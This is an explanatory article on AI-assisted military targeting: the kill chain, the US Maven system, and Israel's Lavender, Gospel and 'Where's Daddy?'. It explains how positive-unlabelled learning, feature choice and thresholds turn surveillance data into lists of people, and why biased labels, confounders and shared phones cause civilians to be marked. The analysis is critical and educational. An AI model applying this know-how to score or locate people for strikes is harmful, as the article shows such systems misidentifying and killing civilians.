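# Automated targeting and the speed of strikes: correlation, causation and accountability in military AI

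## What is automated targeting, and how is a strike decided?

Automated targeting is the use of software to find, rank or propose targets for a military attack, whether or not a person makes the final decision to attack. The software works on surveillance data such as drone video, satellite images, radar returns, intercepted messages and phone location records. Some programs look for objects, such as tanks, and others look for people whose data resemble those of known fighters. The armed forces that use these programs generally describe the output as a proposal that a person approves or rejects.

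Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) lists the United States, NATO, Israel and both sides in Ukraine among the users. The best-documented system is the US military's Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. It combines sensor data and supports target selection. A Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) said it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. Poland has since signed a contract for it, as Adamowski (2026) reports in *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*.

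### From finding a target to striking it

Armed forces divide an attack into steps that together form the targeting cycle, commonly called the kill chain in the military. The usual version has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. General John Jumper proposed it for the US Air Force in the 1990s, according to EBSCO's *Kill chain*. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's targeting manual, *JP 3-60* (2018), places these steps inside a longer planning process that begins with a commander's objectives. Allied forces use a close variant that adds a step, "exploit", before "assess" (NATO, 2022).

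Take a truck that carries a rocket launcher. It hides in a wood outside a town and comes out to fire on a base.

To find the truck, a drone films the roads around the wood. An analyst once had to watch all of that video, and often nobody did. Now a computer-vision model, a program that has learned from labelled images what military vehicles look like, marks the truck with a yellow box on the user's screen, as CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes. The analyst confirms or corrects the label. Ukraine's recognition software identifies 70% of enemy equipment in real time, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *What is the kill chain*. The ministry does not give the share of the software's detections that are wrong, such as a tractor marked as a military vehicle. Under US doctrine, a detection is only an "emerging target" at first, and staff may discard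 it, keep watching it, hand it to the planners or pursue it.

Fixing the truck means establishing exactly where and what it is. Operators point other sensors at the location, and the software overlays the radar, signals and images on a single map. CSIS notes that before Maven, analysts sometimes worked from printouts collected at terminals in different places. This step should end in a "positive identification", which means somebody has to be satisfied that the truck is a launcher. The Joint Chiefs of Staff define the term as an identification derived from observing and analysing the target's characteristics.

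When the vehicle drives off, tracking begins. Software can follow it through the video, while people decide which drones to pull from other tasks to keep it in view. If they lose it, they go back to fixing its position, and perhaps to finding it again.

The decision to attack comes in the fourth step, confusingly also called "target". Staff check that the truck fits the commander's objectives, that the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders on when troops may use force) permit an attack, and that nothing on the no-strike list prevents one. They also estimate the damage to civilians and their property. Meanwhile, the software ranks the aircraft and other weapons within reach by time to strike, distance and fuel, and sends the request up the chain of command. An authorised officer approves or refuses the strike. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that this step can take a long time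 because it has so many requirements. Faster software in the earlier steps therefore means that more trucks per hour reach the step that requires most of the human judgement.

Engaging means sending the order and firing. In Maven, the user can issue the order from the same screen that showed the yellow box. The crew should keep checking what it is about to hit, since a bus that stops beside the truck changes the decision. Assessing means studying the video afterwards to judge whether the weapon struck, what it did to the launcher and whether to strike again. The software monitors the scene and stores the reports. In US doctrine, this first assessment covers the state of the target, and the assessment of harm to civilians comes in a later phase.

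### Planned strikes, sudden strikes and the rules for both

The truck is a target of opportunity. Nobody had scheduled an attack on it, so staff had to handle it within the current day's operations. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this dynamic targeting. Deliberate targeting deals with targets that planners already know about, such as a headquarters or an ammunition depot. Analysts compile a folder on the target, other agencies vet it, and a commander's staff validate it and put it on a target list. Planners then assign a weapon and usually a time. Some cases fall between the two. For example, planners may prepare an attack in full but leave its timing open until the target appears.

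The same general intelligence standards apply to planned strikes and to strikes on targets of opportunity, but US doctrine allows forces to strike a target of opportunity with less detailed knowledge of it. The obvious danger in such a strike is haste. Errors in a planned strike can be harder to notice, because a building's use may change without anyone updating its target folder. The doctrine therefore calls for staff to check, before execution, whether planned targets still serve their purpose and whether their locations are accurate. Software can contribute to both kinds of strike, by spotting a truck on the day it is hit or by adding targets to a list months ahead.

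Three rules of the law of armed conflict govern every attack, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) affirms that they apply to the use of AI as they do to any other means of warfare.

- Distinction: attackers may direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives.
- Proportionality: they may not launch an attack if the civilian harm they expect is excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate.
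- Precautions: they must take constant care to spare civilians, which includes doing everything feasible to confirm that a target is a lawful one before attacking it.

### Advice to a person, or a weapon that chooses

The software in the truck example is a decision-support system, because it advised and an officer decided. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, puts Maven in the same category. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it, according to the ICRC definition used by the Centre for Feminist Foreign Policy (2025). In the same wood, such a weapon might be a munition that circles overhead and dives at the first object its sensor classifies as a launcher. Forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision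 (ICRC, 2026).

ICRC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* points out that one type of software can either advise on targeting or directly control a weapon. The two uses differ in the procedure around the software, and military officers put great weight on that procedure. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, distinguishes AI "supporting" the kill chain from AI "controlling" it. Admiral Brad Cooper, the US commander in the war with Iran, has promised that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

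Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thinks the separation is "pretty superficial in practice". In an interview for Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, she cited automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which the time pressure of war makes worse. If an officer glances at a hundred proposals and confirms them all, the targets are the same ones an autonomous weapon running the same software would have hit. This could happen without breaking Cooper's promise, which covers who gives the order but not what that person looks at, for how long, or whether he or she ever refuses.

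Her argument still leaves some difference between the two kinds of system. An officer who can refuse a strike may know something missing from the data, such as a ceasefire or a funeral that afternoon, and a court can later ask that officer for reasons. But the value of having a person there depends on how much that person checks, so in practice the difference is a matter of degree. Zhou and Greipl (2024), in *Artificial intelligence in military decision making*, therefore ask how to preserve human judgement in the legal decisions themselves. *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, a statement by the British campaign group Article 36, goes further and calls on states to stop basing target recommendations on AI until they have agreed rules for it.

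### From signature strikes to Maven

Militaries attacked people for fitting a pattern before they had automated targeting software. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States sent armed drones over Pakistan, Yemen, Somalia and other countries. The same aircraft could watch a target and fire at it (Newcastle University, 2026), so one crew could carry out almost the whole targeting cycle. Some of these attacks were signature strikes, which target unidentified people because their behaviour fits a pattern. A group of armed men travelling between suspected training camps, for example, might qualify as a target. Human analysts judged by eye whether the behaviour fitted the pattern.

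The drones also recorded far more video than those analysts could watch. In April 2017 Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, set up a small team to deal with the backlog. In his memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), he first assigned it to detect and classify objects in drone video from the campaign against Islamic State. Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran the project, spoke of 38 classes of object and hoped that one analyst might eventually do two or three times as much work. He said in the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End* that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon".

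The algorithms reached Iraq, Syria and Somalia that December, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars that draws on the journalist Katrina Manson's book about the project. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir replaced it. A year later, during the US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed two men. A survivor said they were farm labourers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim. Cukor's statement still held in the narrow sense that a person gave the order, but the software had identified the vehicle for that person.

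Palantir's platform, the Maven Smart System, combined the separate data feeds, and the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps refined it in exercises that Probasco observed and documented. By 2024, the version at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Later versions added large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to answer analysts' questions and suggest courses of action. Maven began as a project to spot things in video and grew into a tool for planning whole operations, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. Every US regional command was already using it in March 2026, when the Pentagon decided to make it a program of record, which gives it stable funding, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

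Israel's military created a targeting directorate in 2019 to produce more targets. Its software came to include the Gospel, which proposes buildings as targets, and Lavender, which scores people. Chatham House quotes the military as describing its information systems as "merely tools for analysts in the target identification process".

### Correlation, causation and evidence

Lavender and the yellow box are both examples of correlation-based targeting, which means proposing a target because its data resemble the data of known targets. Whether that resemblance is a good reason to attack depends on three ideas that people easily confuse.

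Two things correlate when they occur together more often than they would if they were unrelated. One thing causes another when changing the first would change the second. An observation is evidence for a claim when it is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false, and the greater the difference, the stronger the evidence.

Yellow-stained fingers show the difference between correlation, causation and evidence. Stained fingers correlate with lung cancer because smoking causes both, so scrubbing off the stains does not prevent the cancer. The stains are still evidence. A doctor who sees them has some reason to suspect that the patient smokes and to order a scan. She has no reason to start chemotherapy, because most smokers do not have lung cancer and some people with yellow fingers have never smoked but cook with turmeric. How useful the stain is as evidence depends on what caused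 it and what the doctor plans to do about it.

US doctrine uses "correlation" in a narrower technical sense, to mean matching data from several sensors about one object. In the manual, the Joint Chiefs of Staff define a target as something that "performs a function for the adversary", require a causal link between each target and the commander's objectives, and concede that functions are often hard to discern. Resemblance is only indirect evidence of function. For the truck, that evidence is fairly strong, since most things that look like a rocket launcher are launchers or decoys. It is much weaker for a person. A phone that is repeatedly near the phones of known fighters may belong to another fighter, so the pattern counts as evidence. But the phone may also belong to their driver, a brother or the man who sells them bread, and its movements would look much the same.

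## How do correlations in surveillance data become a list of targets?

Surveillance data may show that a phone is often near the phones of known fighters, but that is one record among billions. To get a list of names from such records, an intelligence service has to collect data on a whole population and reduce the data to features. It then has to train a program on people it already believes to be fighters, score everyone else, and set a threshold. It passes the names above the threshold to the staff who plan attacks.

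Most of the public evidence about this process comes from Gaza. For *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, Abraham (2024) interviewed six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI-generated targets. Human Rights Watch compared such press reports with official statements and with data that the military had put online, apparently by mistake. Two senior officers of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, had described a similar system before the war. The unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, did so in a 2021 book under a pen name, and the head of its AI centre, "Colonel Yoav", in a February 2023 lecture.

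### Collecting data and choosing features

Israel's control over Gaza has given it records on most of the territory's 2.3 million residents. The data include satellite images, phone locations, camera footage, payments, call records and information on family relations, according to the computer scientist Rainer Rehak in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the German news site Netzpolitik. A state can also gather some of this data from a distance. Israel has had access to Lebanon's databases of phone subscribers and vehicle registrations for two decades, according to a retired Lebanese general in The Spokesman-Review.

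Someone or some program then has to match each record to the right person, and the first errors arise here. Abraham's sources said that Lavender sometimes marked residents who shared a name and nickname with an operative, or who used a phone that an operative had once owned. Facial recognition can also make the match. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims* describes alleged military documents on the use of Amazon's software for this purpose during the war. The later steps use only the merged file, so if it assigns a phone to the wrong man, that phone's calls are counted as his.

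A scoring program needs that file converted into features, which are properties that have a value for every person. A month of location records might become a count of the nights a phone spent in the same building as a known fighter's phone. Sariel's examples include belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing address often. He wrote of "hundreds and thousands" of features. In his scheme, people choose the first features, and the program later finds more by itself.

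The program finds features by keeping any property that helps separate known fighters from everyone else, even if no one can explain why it helps. Fighters may change phones to escape surveillance, while other people change them because a screen breaks or a brother needs one, but the number of changes can be the same whatever the reason.

War can also change what a feature indicates. On 13 October 2023 the Israeli military ordered everyone in northern Gaza, more than a million people, to move south. A recent change of address may have been useful evidence in 2021, but after that order it was very weak evidence. Retraining on newer data could correct for this if staff noticed the problem. Human Rights Watch points out that nobody without access to Lavender can know exactly which features it uses.

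### Training on a list of known fighters

Developers normally train a classifier on labelled examples of each category it has to distinguish. A spam filter needs emails that people have marked as spam and others they have marked as legitimate. An intelligence service has a list of people it believes to be fighters, but no list of confirmed civilians, because nobody investigates people just to confirm that they are civilians. Everyone not on the list of fighters is unlabelled, and some of them are fighters.

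Positive-unlabelled learning is a set of techniques for this situation. According to Human Rights Watch, the tool in Colonel Yoav's lecture used it "for finding new terrorists". Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, also used it to look for proteins that belonged in a specialised biological database but were missing from it. They had 2,453 records from the database and 4,906 unlabelled records from a general collection, and 348 of the unlabelled records turned out to belong.

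The program first learns to tell people on the list from people who are not on it. For someone with features x, its output approximates p(labelled | x), the chance that a person with those features is on the list. The military wants a different quantity, p(fighter | x), the chance that such a person is a fighter. Elkan and Noto proved that the two can differ by only a constant factor:

p(labelled | x) = c · p(fighter | x)

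Here c is the share of all fighters whom the military already has on its list. The result follows because a person is on the list only if he is a fighter and the military has found out about him. The chance of both is the chance that he is a fighter times the chance that the military knows about him if he is. If that second chance is the same for every fighter, it equals c.

Suppose one fighter in five is on the military's list, so c, the chance that a fighter is listed, is 0.2. If 12% of the people with a certain profile are on the list, dividing 0.12 by 0.2 gives 0.6, so 60% of the people with that profile are fighters. The program's raw output should never exceed c, because even a man who is certainly a fighter has only a one-in-five chance of being on the list. Elkan and Noto estimated c by averaging the program's output over known positives held out of training. In a test on artificial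 data, their estimate was 0.1928 and the true value was 0.2. A service that only wants to rank people can skip the division, since dividing every score by the same number doesn't change the order.

The equation assumes that the list contains no civilians and that the fighters on it are a random sample of all fighters, or, as Elkan and Noto put it, "selected completely at random".

### Five people and three features

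The table uses an invented town to show what happens when the second assumption fails. The program uses three features, and the military has identified one in five fighters. The fifth column gives the share of people with the same values for all three features who are on the military's list. The last column divides that share by 0.2, the fraction of fighters the military has identified.

| Person | In a chat group with a known fighter | New phone this year | New address this year | Share on the list | Estimated chance of being a fighter |
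|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighter unknown to the military | yes | yes | yes | 12% | 60% |
| Ambulance driver | yes | yes | yes | 12% | 60% |
| Baker | yes | no | no | 4% | 20% |
| Displaced teacher | no | yes | yes | 2% | 10% |
| Fighter who stays off the phone | no | no | no | 0.1% | 0.5% |

At a threshold of 50%, the software proposes the first fighter and the ambulance driver. No threshold can separate these two because their answers are identical. Only a fourth feature or a human investigator could tell them apart. At 15% the baker joins the list, and at 10% the teacher does. The military would have to mark nearly the whole town to reach the fighter who stays off the phone.

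These estimates assume that every fighter was equally likely to be found. Suppose instead that the military discovers fighters mainly by reading chat groups. It still knows one in five fighters overall, but it knows 40% of those who use such groups and only 5% of those who do not. The shares on the list and the scores stay the same, but the true chances now come from dividing the shares by 40% or 5% instead of 20%. The chance falls to 30% for the first two people and to 10% for the baker. For people with the teacher's profile it rises to 40%, the highest of all, although the software ranks them below the baker. The score therefore partly measures how easily the military's methods detect a fighter of that kind.

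In general, the chance that the military knows about a fighter varies with the fighter's features x, so this chance replaces the constant c. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) consider this the usual situation in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, noting that most data of this type suffer from selection bias because the labelled cases may be the ones that were easier to obtain or more obvious. Bekker and Davis's survey *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018) includes a milder version in which the most obvious positives are the most likely to be labelled. The ranking then stays the same, because both factors rise together, but the scores exaggerate the distance between the top and the bottom.

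Statisticians can correct for part of the bias. Bekker and colleagues improved their classifiers by accounting for it, even when they did not know how the labels were assigned. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration*, a more recent paper, still describes biased labels as "particularly challenging".

The random-sample assumption looks weak in Gaza. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. told him that Israel "didn't know who the junior operatives were" because it had not routinely tracked them before the war. The military used Lavender largely to find these junior men. A list compiled before the war would presumably have held mostly people of higher rank, or people whose phones Israel already monitored, and junior operatives may live and communicate differently from them.

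The other assumption may also have failed. A source who worked with Lavender's data science team said that the training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not regard as militants. If he is right, the program would have given higher scores to other people who communicate like rescue workers. In the invented town, adding a few ambulance drivers to the list of known fighters would raise the scores of all the other ambulance drivers.

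### Lavender's scores and the moving threshold

Lavender gives almost every resident of Gaza a rating from 1 to 100, according to Abraham's sources. In the Netzpolitik interview, the lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock calls this rating the probability that a person belongs to a militant group or is close to one, while Rehak calls it a statistical "likeness" converted into points. Converting a likeness into a probability requires a step such as dividing by c, and that step depends on an assumption about how the military found the fighters it already knows about. If the scale records only likeness, a rating of 80 does not mean that 80 in 100 such people are militants.

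People choose the threshold. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," Colonel Yoav said in his lecture. One natural threshold, given by Elkan and Noto, is half of c, the point where a person is as likely as not to be a positive case. A military can set it higher to spare civilians or lower to get more names.

On days when the military ran out of people with high enough ratings, B. said, superiors shouted at the staff to bring more targets, and "we attacked at a lower threshold". He said the number of people marked peaked at 37,000, but kept changing with "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". At times, he said, the machine marked police officers and civil defence personnel.

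Two adjustments could have had this effect. Lowering the threshold adds people who resemble the known fighters less closely. Widening the definition of an operative changes whom the program compares people with, so a policeman can receive a high rating because he closely resembles other policemen. Raising the threshold would not remove him from the list.

In earlier wars, Abraham's sources said, a "human target" was a senior commander, and an officer built a case against each one by cross-checking the evidence and finding out where he lived. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, the military decided to treat every member of Hamas's armed wing as such a target, whatever his rank. Officers could not build tens of thousands of cases by hand, so the new policy created a demand for automated lists. About two weeks into the war, after staff checked a sample and put Lavender's accuracy at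 90%, the military approved the automatic use of its lists, according to the same sources.

Developers could in principle use known errors to improve the next round of training. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, finds no indication that the military had a process for correcting the model while it was in use. Without such a process, developers learn nothing when the software wrongly marks a civilian, and people with the same profile keep the same score.

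### From a name to a house: Where's Daddy? and the Gospel

A pilot cannot aim a strike with only a name and a rating. Woodcock says Lavender's results therefore go to coordination and timing systems, and from there into the attack schedules of aircraft, artillery and ground troops.

One of these intermediate systems, "Where's Daddy?", tracks the phones of marked people and alerts an operator when one of them enters a particular place. According to Abraham's sources, that place was usually the family home, because the military found it easier to locate people there than during military activity. B. said that a marked person became a target as soon as he was at home. For a junior suspect, the remaining check was whether the voice was male, and it took about 20 seconds.

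The alert also depends on the inference that a man is where his phone is. Human Rights Watch considers both common sources of location data, phone masts and GPS, too inaccurate to establish that a specific person is in a specific place. Phones also change hands. B. described a common error in which a target had given his phone to a son or an older brother, and the bomb hit the house of whoever was carrying it. Abraham and Szor (2026) write that in many cases the target was not in the house, in *‘NAZA’*, an article about their documentary film based on interviews with 24 Israeli soldiers. Such a strike can happen even when Lavender has rated the target correctly, because the error is in locating him.

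The Gospel proposes buildings and other structures as targets. According to Human Rights Watch, the target categories include military sites such as tunnels, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets". Power targets are civilian structures that the military attacks to create a shock that puts pressure on Hamas, according to intelligence analysts in media reports. The Jerusalem Post reports that the software processes intercepted communications, satellite footage and social networks, and that its output includes the coordinates of tunnels and rockets. An analyst vets each recommendation, and a senior officer adds those that pass to a "target bank".

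Unlike a tunnel, a family home is on the list because of who lives there, so any error about that person is also an error about the building. Human Rights Watch thinks the Gospel probably also relies on positive-unlabelled learning, but this is an inference, since much less information exists about the Gospel than about Lavender.

### What the Israeli military confirms and denies

The military disputes much of this account. Its statements appear in Abraham's article, IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*, and articles carried by the NZ Herald and the AI Incident Database. They also appear in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), which weighs the two versions.

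| Claim | Standing | The military's reply |
|---|---|---|
| A database combines intelligence on suspected militants | Confirmed: the military acknowledges it | Its purpose is "to cross-reference intelligence sources" |
| Software scores people by their likeness to known militants | Reported by officers; the 2023 lecture describes such a tool, and Human Rights Watch infers that it is Lavender or a close relative | The military uses no AI system "that identifies terrorist operatives" |
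| Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people for attack | Reported by four officers | The database is "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack" |
| Officers adopted the names without examining the evidence | Reported by officers | An analyst must examine each target independently |
| The Gospel proposes structures to attack | Confirmed: the military's own website describes it | An officer must sign off on every recommendation |
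| Where's Daddy? signals when a marked person enters a place | Function confirmed by Human Rights Watch; routine use on family homes reported by officers | The military "outright rejects" that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people at home |

Some of these replies are compatible with the testimony, since a database that cross-references sources can also contain a rating for each person. The denial that any AI system identifies operatives is harder to reconcile with Colonel Yoav's lecture, in which he said of the 2021 fighting that "using the system, we managed to identify Hamas missile squad commanders". The military may mean that the software only makes suggestions and an analyst makes the identification. If so, the two sides disagree less about how the software works than about how officers treated its output.

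Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, two Israeli academics cited by Opinio Juris, support the military on this point, calling the tools only "a very preliminary" part of the process. The six officers Abraham interviewed describe the opposite, at least for junior suspects in the first weeks. They had first-hand knowledge, and some defended the system, which makes a coordinated smear unlikely, but six people cannot show how the whole military worked. Human Rights Watch could not document when and where the military used the tools, or how much other intelligence it combined with them.

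### Recognising objects and questioning documents

The US Maven system uses image recognition to identify objects, so an analyst can look at the picture behind any yellow box and see whether it shows a launcher or a tractor. Lavender rates how likely a person is to belong to an armed group, and membership is not visible in a call record. To check a high rating, an officer has to find a different kind of evidence, such as an intercepted order or a witness.

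A launcher has a launch rail because it fires rockets, which is the function that makes it a military object, but a man may belong to a chat group for many reasons that have nothing to do with fighting.

Image recognition is especially useful where tired people would miss something. Ynetnews' *The bots struck at dawn* gives the example of a drone that flies for ten hours and captures one minute of footage of a concealed missile launcher. The Jerusalem Post reports that the Gospel's software has also helped soldiers find tiny changes in years of satellite images that suggested Hamas had buried something.

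Software can recognise an object without identifying who is using it. In the 2019 raid in Syria, Maven's software correctly detected a vehicle, but the identity of the two men is disputed. Forces can also combine the two methods. A camera might correctly identify a car and a registration database might supply its owner, whose personal rating then determines whether the car is followed. An analyst who checks only the image has not checked the link to the owner or the owner's rating, which are harder to verify.

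*Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) treats Lavender and the Gospel separately. It notes that Israel has played down Lavender by likening it to a glorified Excel sheet. But a spreadsheet that sorts people by their similarity to known fighters can produce the same list as a more elaborate program.

Analysts use language models, such as those in the later versions of Maven, to search and summarise reports. An analyst might ask for everything on a particular warehouse and receive a paragraph that draws on 40 documents. This need not involve a score or threshold. Typical mistakes are omissions and false statements, such as dropping the word "unconfirmed" or merging two men with the same name. The analyst can catch these only by checking the summary against the original documents, which takes up the time it was meant to save.

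Summarising data can also become a way of proposing targets. If someone asks a general-purpose model which men in a district have been in contact with a certain commander, the answer is a list of names. Like Lavender's list, it rests on correlations, but it has no visible number to show how strong they are. *Mind the Gap* (2024) places such models at the centre of what it calls the "covert proliferation" of military surveillance and targeting.

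### Analysis on board the drone

In all these systems, sensors traditionally send their data to a headquarters, where software and people examine it. Israel's air force has moved part of this analysis onto its drones. In June 2026 Haaretz reported on leaked military documents about the onboard computer, called Server in the Sky (SITS). According to a passage quoted in The Canary (2026), the algorithm finds and classifies targets by itself and chooses whether to follow a target or report it. It can send its reports to a command centre, pilots or troops on the ground.

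According to a summary of the report by the Israeli news site Kikar HaShabbat, *המסמכים נחשפים* (2026), the server hands the tracking to another drone if cloud hides a target or a drone has to evade anti-aircraft fire. The summary also describes WAPS, a separate system of ten cameras that lets a single aircraft record about 80 square kilometres at once, more than a fifth of the area of the Gaza Strip. Operators can play the recording backwards from a rocket launch to see where the people who fired the rocket came from.

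This backward tracing yields better evidence than a likeness score because it links people directly to the fighting, following a physical path from the launch to those who were near it. It can still go wrong if the camera loses a car among others or if the driver stopped on the way to drop off a neighbour.

Kikar HaShabbat reports that the military told Haaretz it uses AI only as an aid and that every strike requires an individual human assessment. That reply concerns the decision to attack, but SITS operates earlier, when it selects the footage that anyone on the ground will see. An officer could carefully assess a ten-second clip of a man carrying a long object without learning that the man had been repairing a roof, because the server did not forward the footage that showed it.

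## What does a high score show about a person, and how often is it wrong?

A high score means a person's data look like the data of people whom the military already believes to be fighters. How likely the person is to be a fighter depends on why the data look alike and how rare fighters are in the population the software searches, so the same score can be good evidence in one place and nearly worthless in another.

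### Why would a man keep changing his phone?

Yossi Sariel's examples of suspicious features include changing phones every few months. Analysts at the US National Security Agency had the same idea a decade earlier, for a program that searched Pakistani phone records for al-Qaeda couriers. A slide in the agency's presentation on the program, *SKYNET*, lists "excessive SIM or handset swapping" as a behaviour to look for.

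A fighter may change phones because he thinks somebody is listening, in which case his membership causes the behaviour. War causes it too. "In war, Palestinians change phones all the time," one of Abraham's sources said, because they lose them or give them to a friend or a wife. Family or work can also explain why someone both changes phones and has contact with fighters. A fighter may give his old phone to his younger brother, who then has a different phone and calls the fighter every day. A man who repairs phones may switch between several and have fighters among his customers.

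The military can use the feature without knowing why each person changed phones. It only needs phone changes to be more common among fighters than among other people, and the ratio between the two rates determines how much a change reveals. Suppose that in peacetime 40% of fighters and 10% of other men change phones each year. Fighters are then four times as likely to change phones, so a change multiplies the odds that a man is a fighter by four. In wartime the figures might be 80% and 60%, and a change would multiply the odds by only about 1.3. The causal link remains, because fighters still change phones to avoid surveillance, but a change is weaker evidence because everyone else now has a reason to change phones too.

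A correlation can also exist without any such link when a third factor, called a confounder, influences both things. The table shows two invented districts, one bombed and one quiet. The armed group has recruited more men in the bombed district, and more men there have new phones because bombing destroys phones. Within each district, however, fighters replace their phones exactly as often as everyone else.

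| District | Men | Fighters | Men with a new phone | Fighters with a new phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombed | 1,000 | 100 | 800 | 80 |
| Quiet | 1,000 | 20 | 200 | 4 |
| Both together | 2,000 | 120 | 1,000 | 84 |

Across both districts, 8.4% of the men with a new phone are fighters, against 3.6% of the men without one. A program trained on these data would raise the score of anyone with a new phone. But if a man's district is known, his phone doesn't help predict whether he is a fighter. In the bombed district 10% of men are fighters, and in the quiet one 2% are, whether or not they have a new phone.

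Developers can fix the problem in this example by giving the program each man's district. They cannot correct for a confounder missing from the data, such as a job or a friendship that nobody recorded. If the bombing spreads until 80% of men in the quiet district have new phones too, the correlation disappears, because 6% of men are fighters whether or not they have a new phone. The program would keep adding points for new phones until somebody retrained it.

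Viveros Álvarez (2024), in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, warns that software could mark people because of links as remote as having attended the same school as a fighter. She also imagines a program that, after fighters misuse one ambulance, learns to treat all ambulances as targets. Both cases are hypothetical, but they follow the same logic as the example of the new phones.

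In an interview for *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (Brumfiel, 2023), Heidy Khlaaf objected to the whole method, saying that AI systems work from correlations in historical data and not from "reasoning, factual evidence, or 'causation'". She is right about causation, but a correlation can still be evidence, as it was with the stained fingers. The strength of that evidence, however, depends on conditions that the score does not show.

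### Missing examples, old records and shared phones

Training labels can be biased because a military finds some kinds of fighters more easily than others, but also because the data leaves out possible targets that analysts rejected. *Gaza Conflict 2021 Assessment* (2021) mostly admires Israel's use of AI in the May 2021 war. Its publisher, the Jewish Institute for National Security of America (JINSA), promotes closer ties between the Israeli and US armed forces. The report nevertheless notes one limitation, which is that the military had no data to train its algorithms on what is not a target. Analysts had rejected many possible targets over the years, but nobody had kept the records.

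Those rejected cases are probably the most useful examples of civilians that an intelligence service could have. Analysts might suspect a man for weeks because he visits one fighter after another, then find out that he delivers cooking gas. Without people like him in the data, the program learns to distinguish fighters from the average resident, who may have little contact with Hamas, so it may mistake someone like him for a fighter. The missing records also make it hard to measure how often it makes that mistake. Blaise Misztal, JINSA's vice president for policy, told Brumfiel two years after the war that he hoped the military had been able to fix the problem.

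Even correct records go out of date. Human Rights Watch found population figures that matched a ten-year-old census among data the Israeli military had put online by mistake. The military apparently used these figures to follow the evacuation of northern Gaza and project civilian harm, so they are not evidence about Lavender's inputs. But a score can also reflect outdated information, because a man's old calls and chat groups remain in the file after he leaves Hamas. One of Abraham's sources asked whether such a man still counts as an operative.

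Phones are also poor stand-ins for people. Human Rights Watch cites figures from Gaza's telecommunications ministry showing 1,041,198 active mobile subscriptions before October 2023, which is fewer than one for every two of Gaza's about 2.3 million residents. Many residents are small children, but some households must have shared phones, and a shared phone's record mixes the calls and movements of everyone who uses it. If one of four people who share a phone is a fighter, his activity may raise the other three's scores.

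Power cuts can also make ordinary residents look like couriers. The NSA slide lists phones that are frequently switched off as another sign of a courier. After October 2023 Israel cut the power lines to Gaza, and Gaza's only power station stopped working, so residents had trouble keeping their phones charged. A program that had learned this sign in peacetime would have found it across Gaza.

### When strikes become training data

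JINSA describes a "virtuous cycle" in which Israel's algorithms learned patterns from existing data, used them to find more targets in new data, and became faster and better at finding them. But unless someone reliably determines which of the new targets were real, the same cycle can reinforce a mistake.

Suppose 100 men share a profile and ten of them are fighters. The military kills 20 of the 100, including two of the fighters, and records all 20 as dead fighters. If developers then add these records to the training data, 18 of the 20 new examples of fighters will be wrong. The program will then give the 80 survivors higher scores, although nobody has learned anything new about them.

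Some Israeli units recorded people as terrorists after killing them. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* quotes an intelligence source who had accompanied troops on the ground as saying, "People are promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death." It also describes a battalion in Rafah that killed about 100 Palestinians and listed all of them as terrorists, although an officer in the battalion testified that all but two were unarmed.

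No public evidence shows that anyone trained Lavender on such reports. The military's intelligence directorate also keeps a stricter database of fighters it is sure the military has killed, each linked to a specific piece of intelligence. Training on that database would be much safer than training on the field reports. But the database would still leave out civilians killed by mistake, the cases from which a program could learn to avoid the same error.

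### The case for predicting without causes

A program can predict well without any model of causes. A bank's fraud filter may learn that stolen cards are often used to buy petrol and then electronics within an hour. The filter will stop a good share of these thieves even if the bank does not know why they do this.

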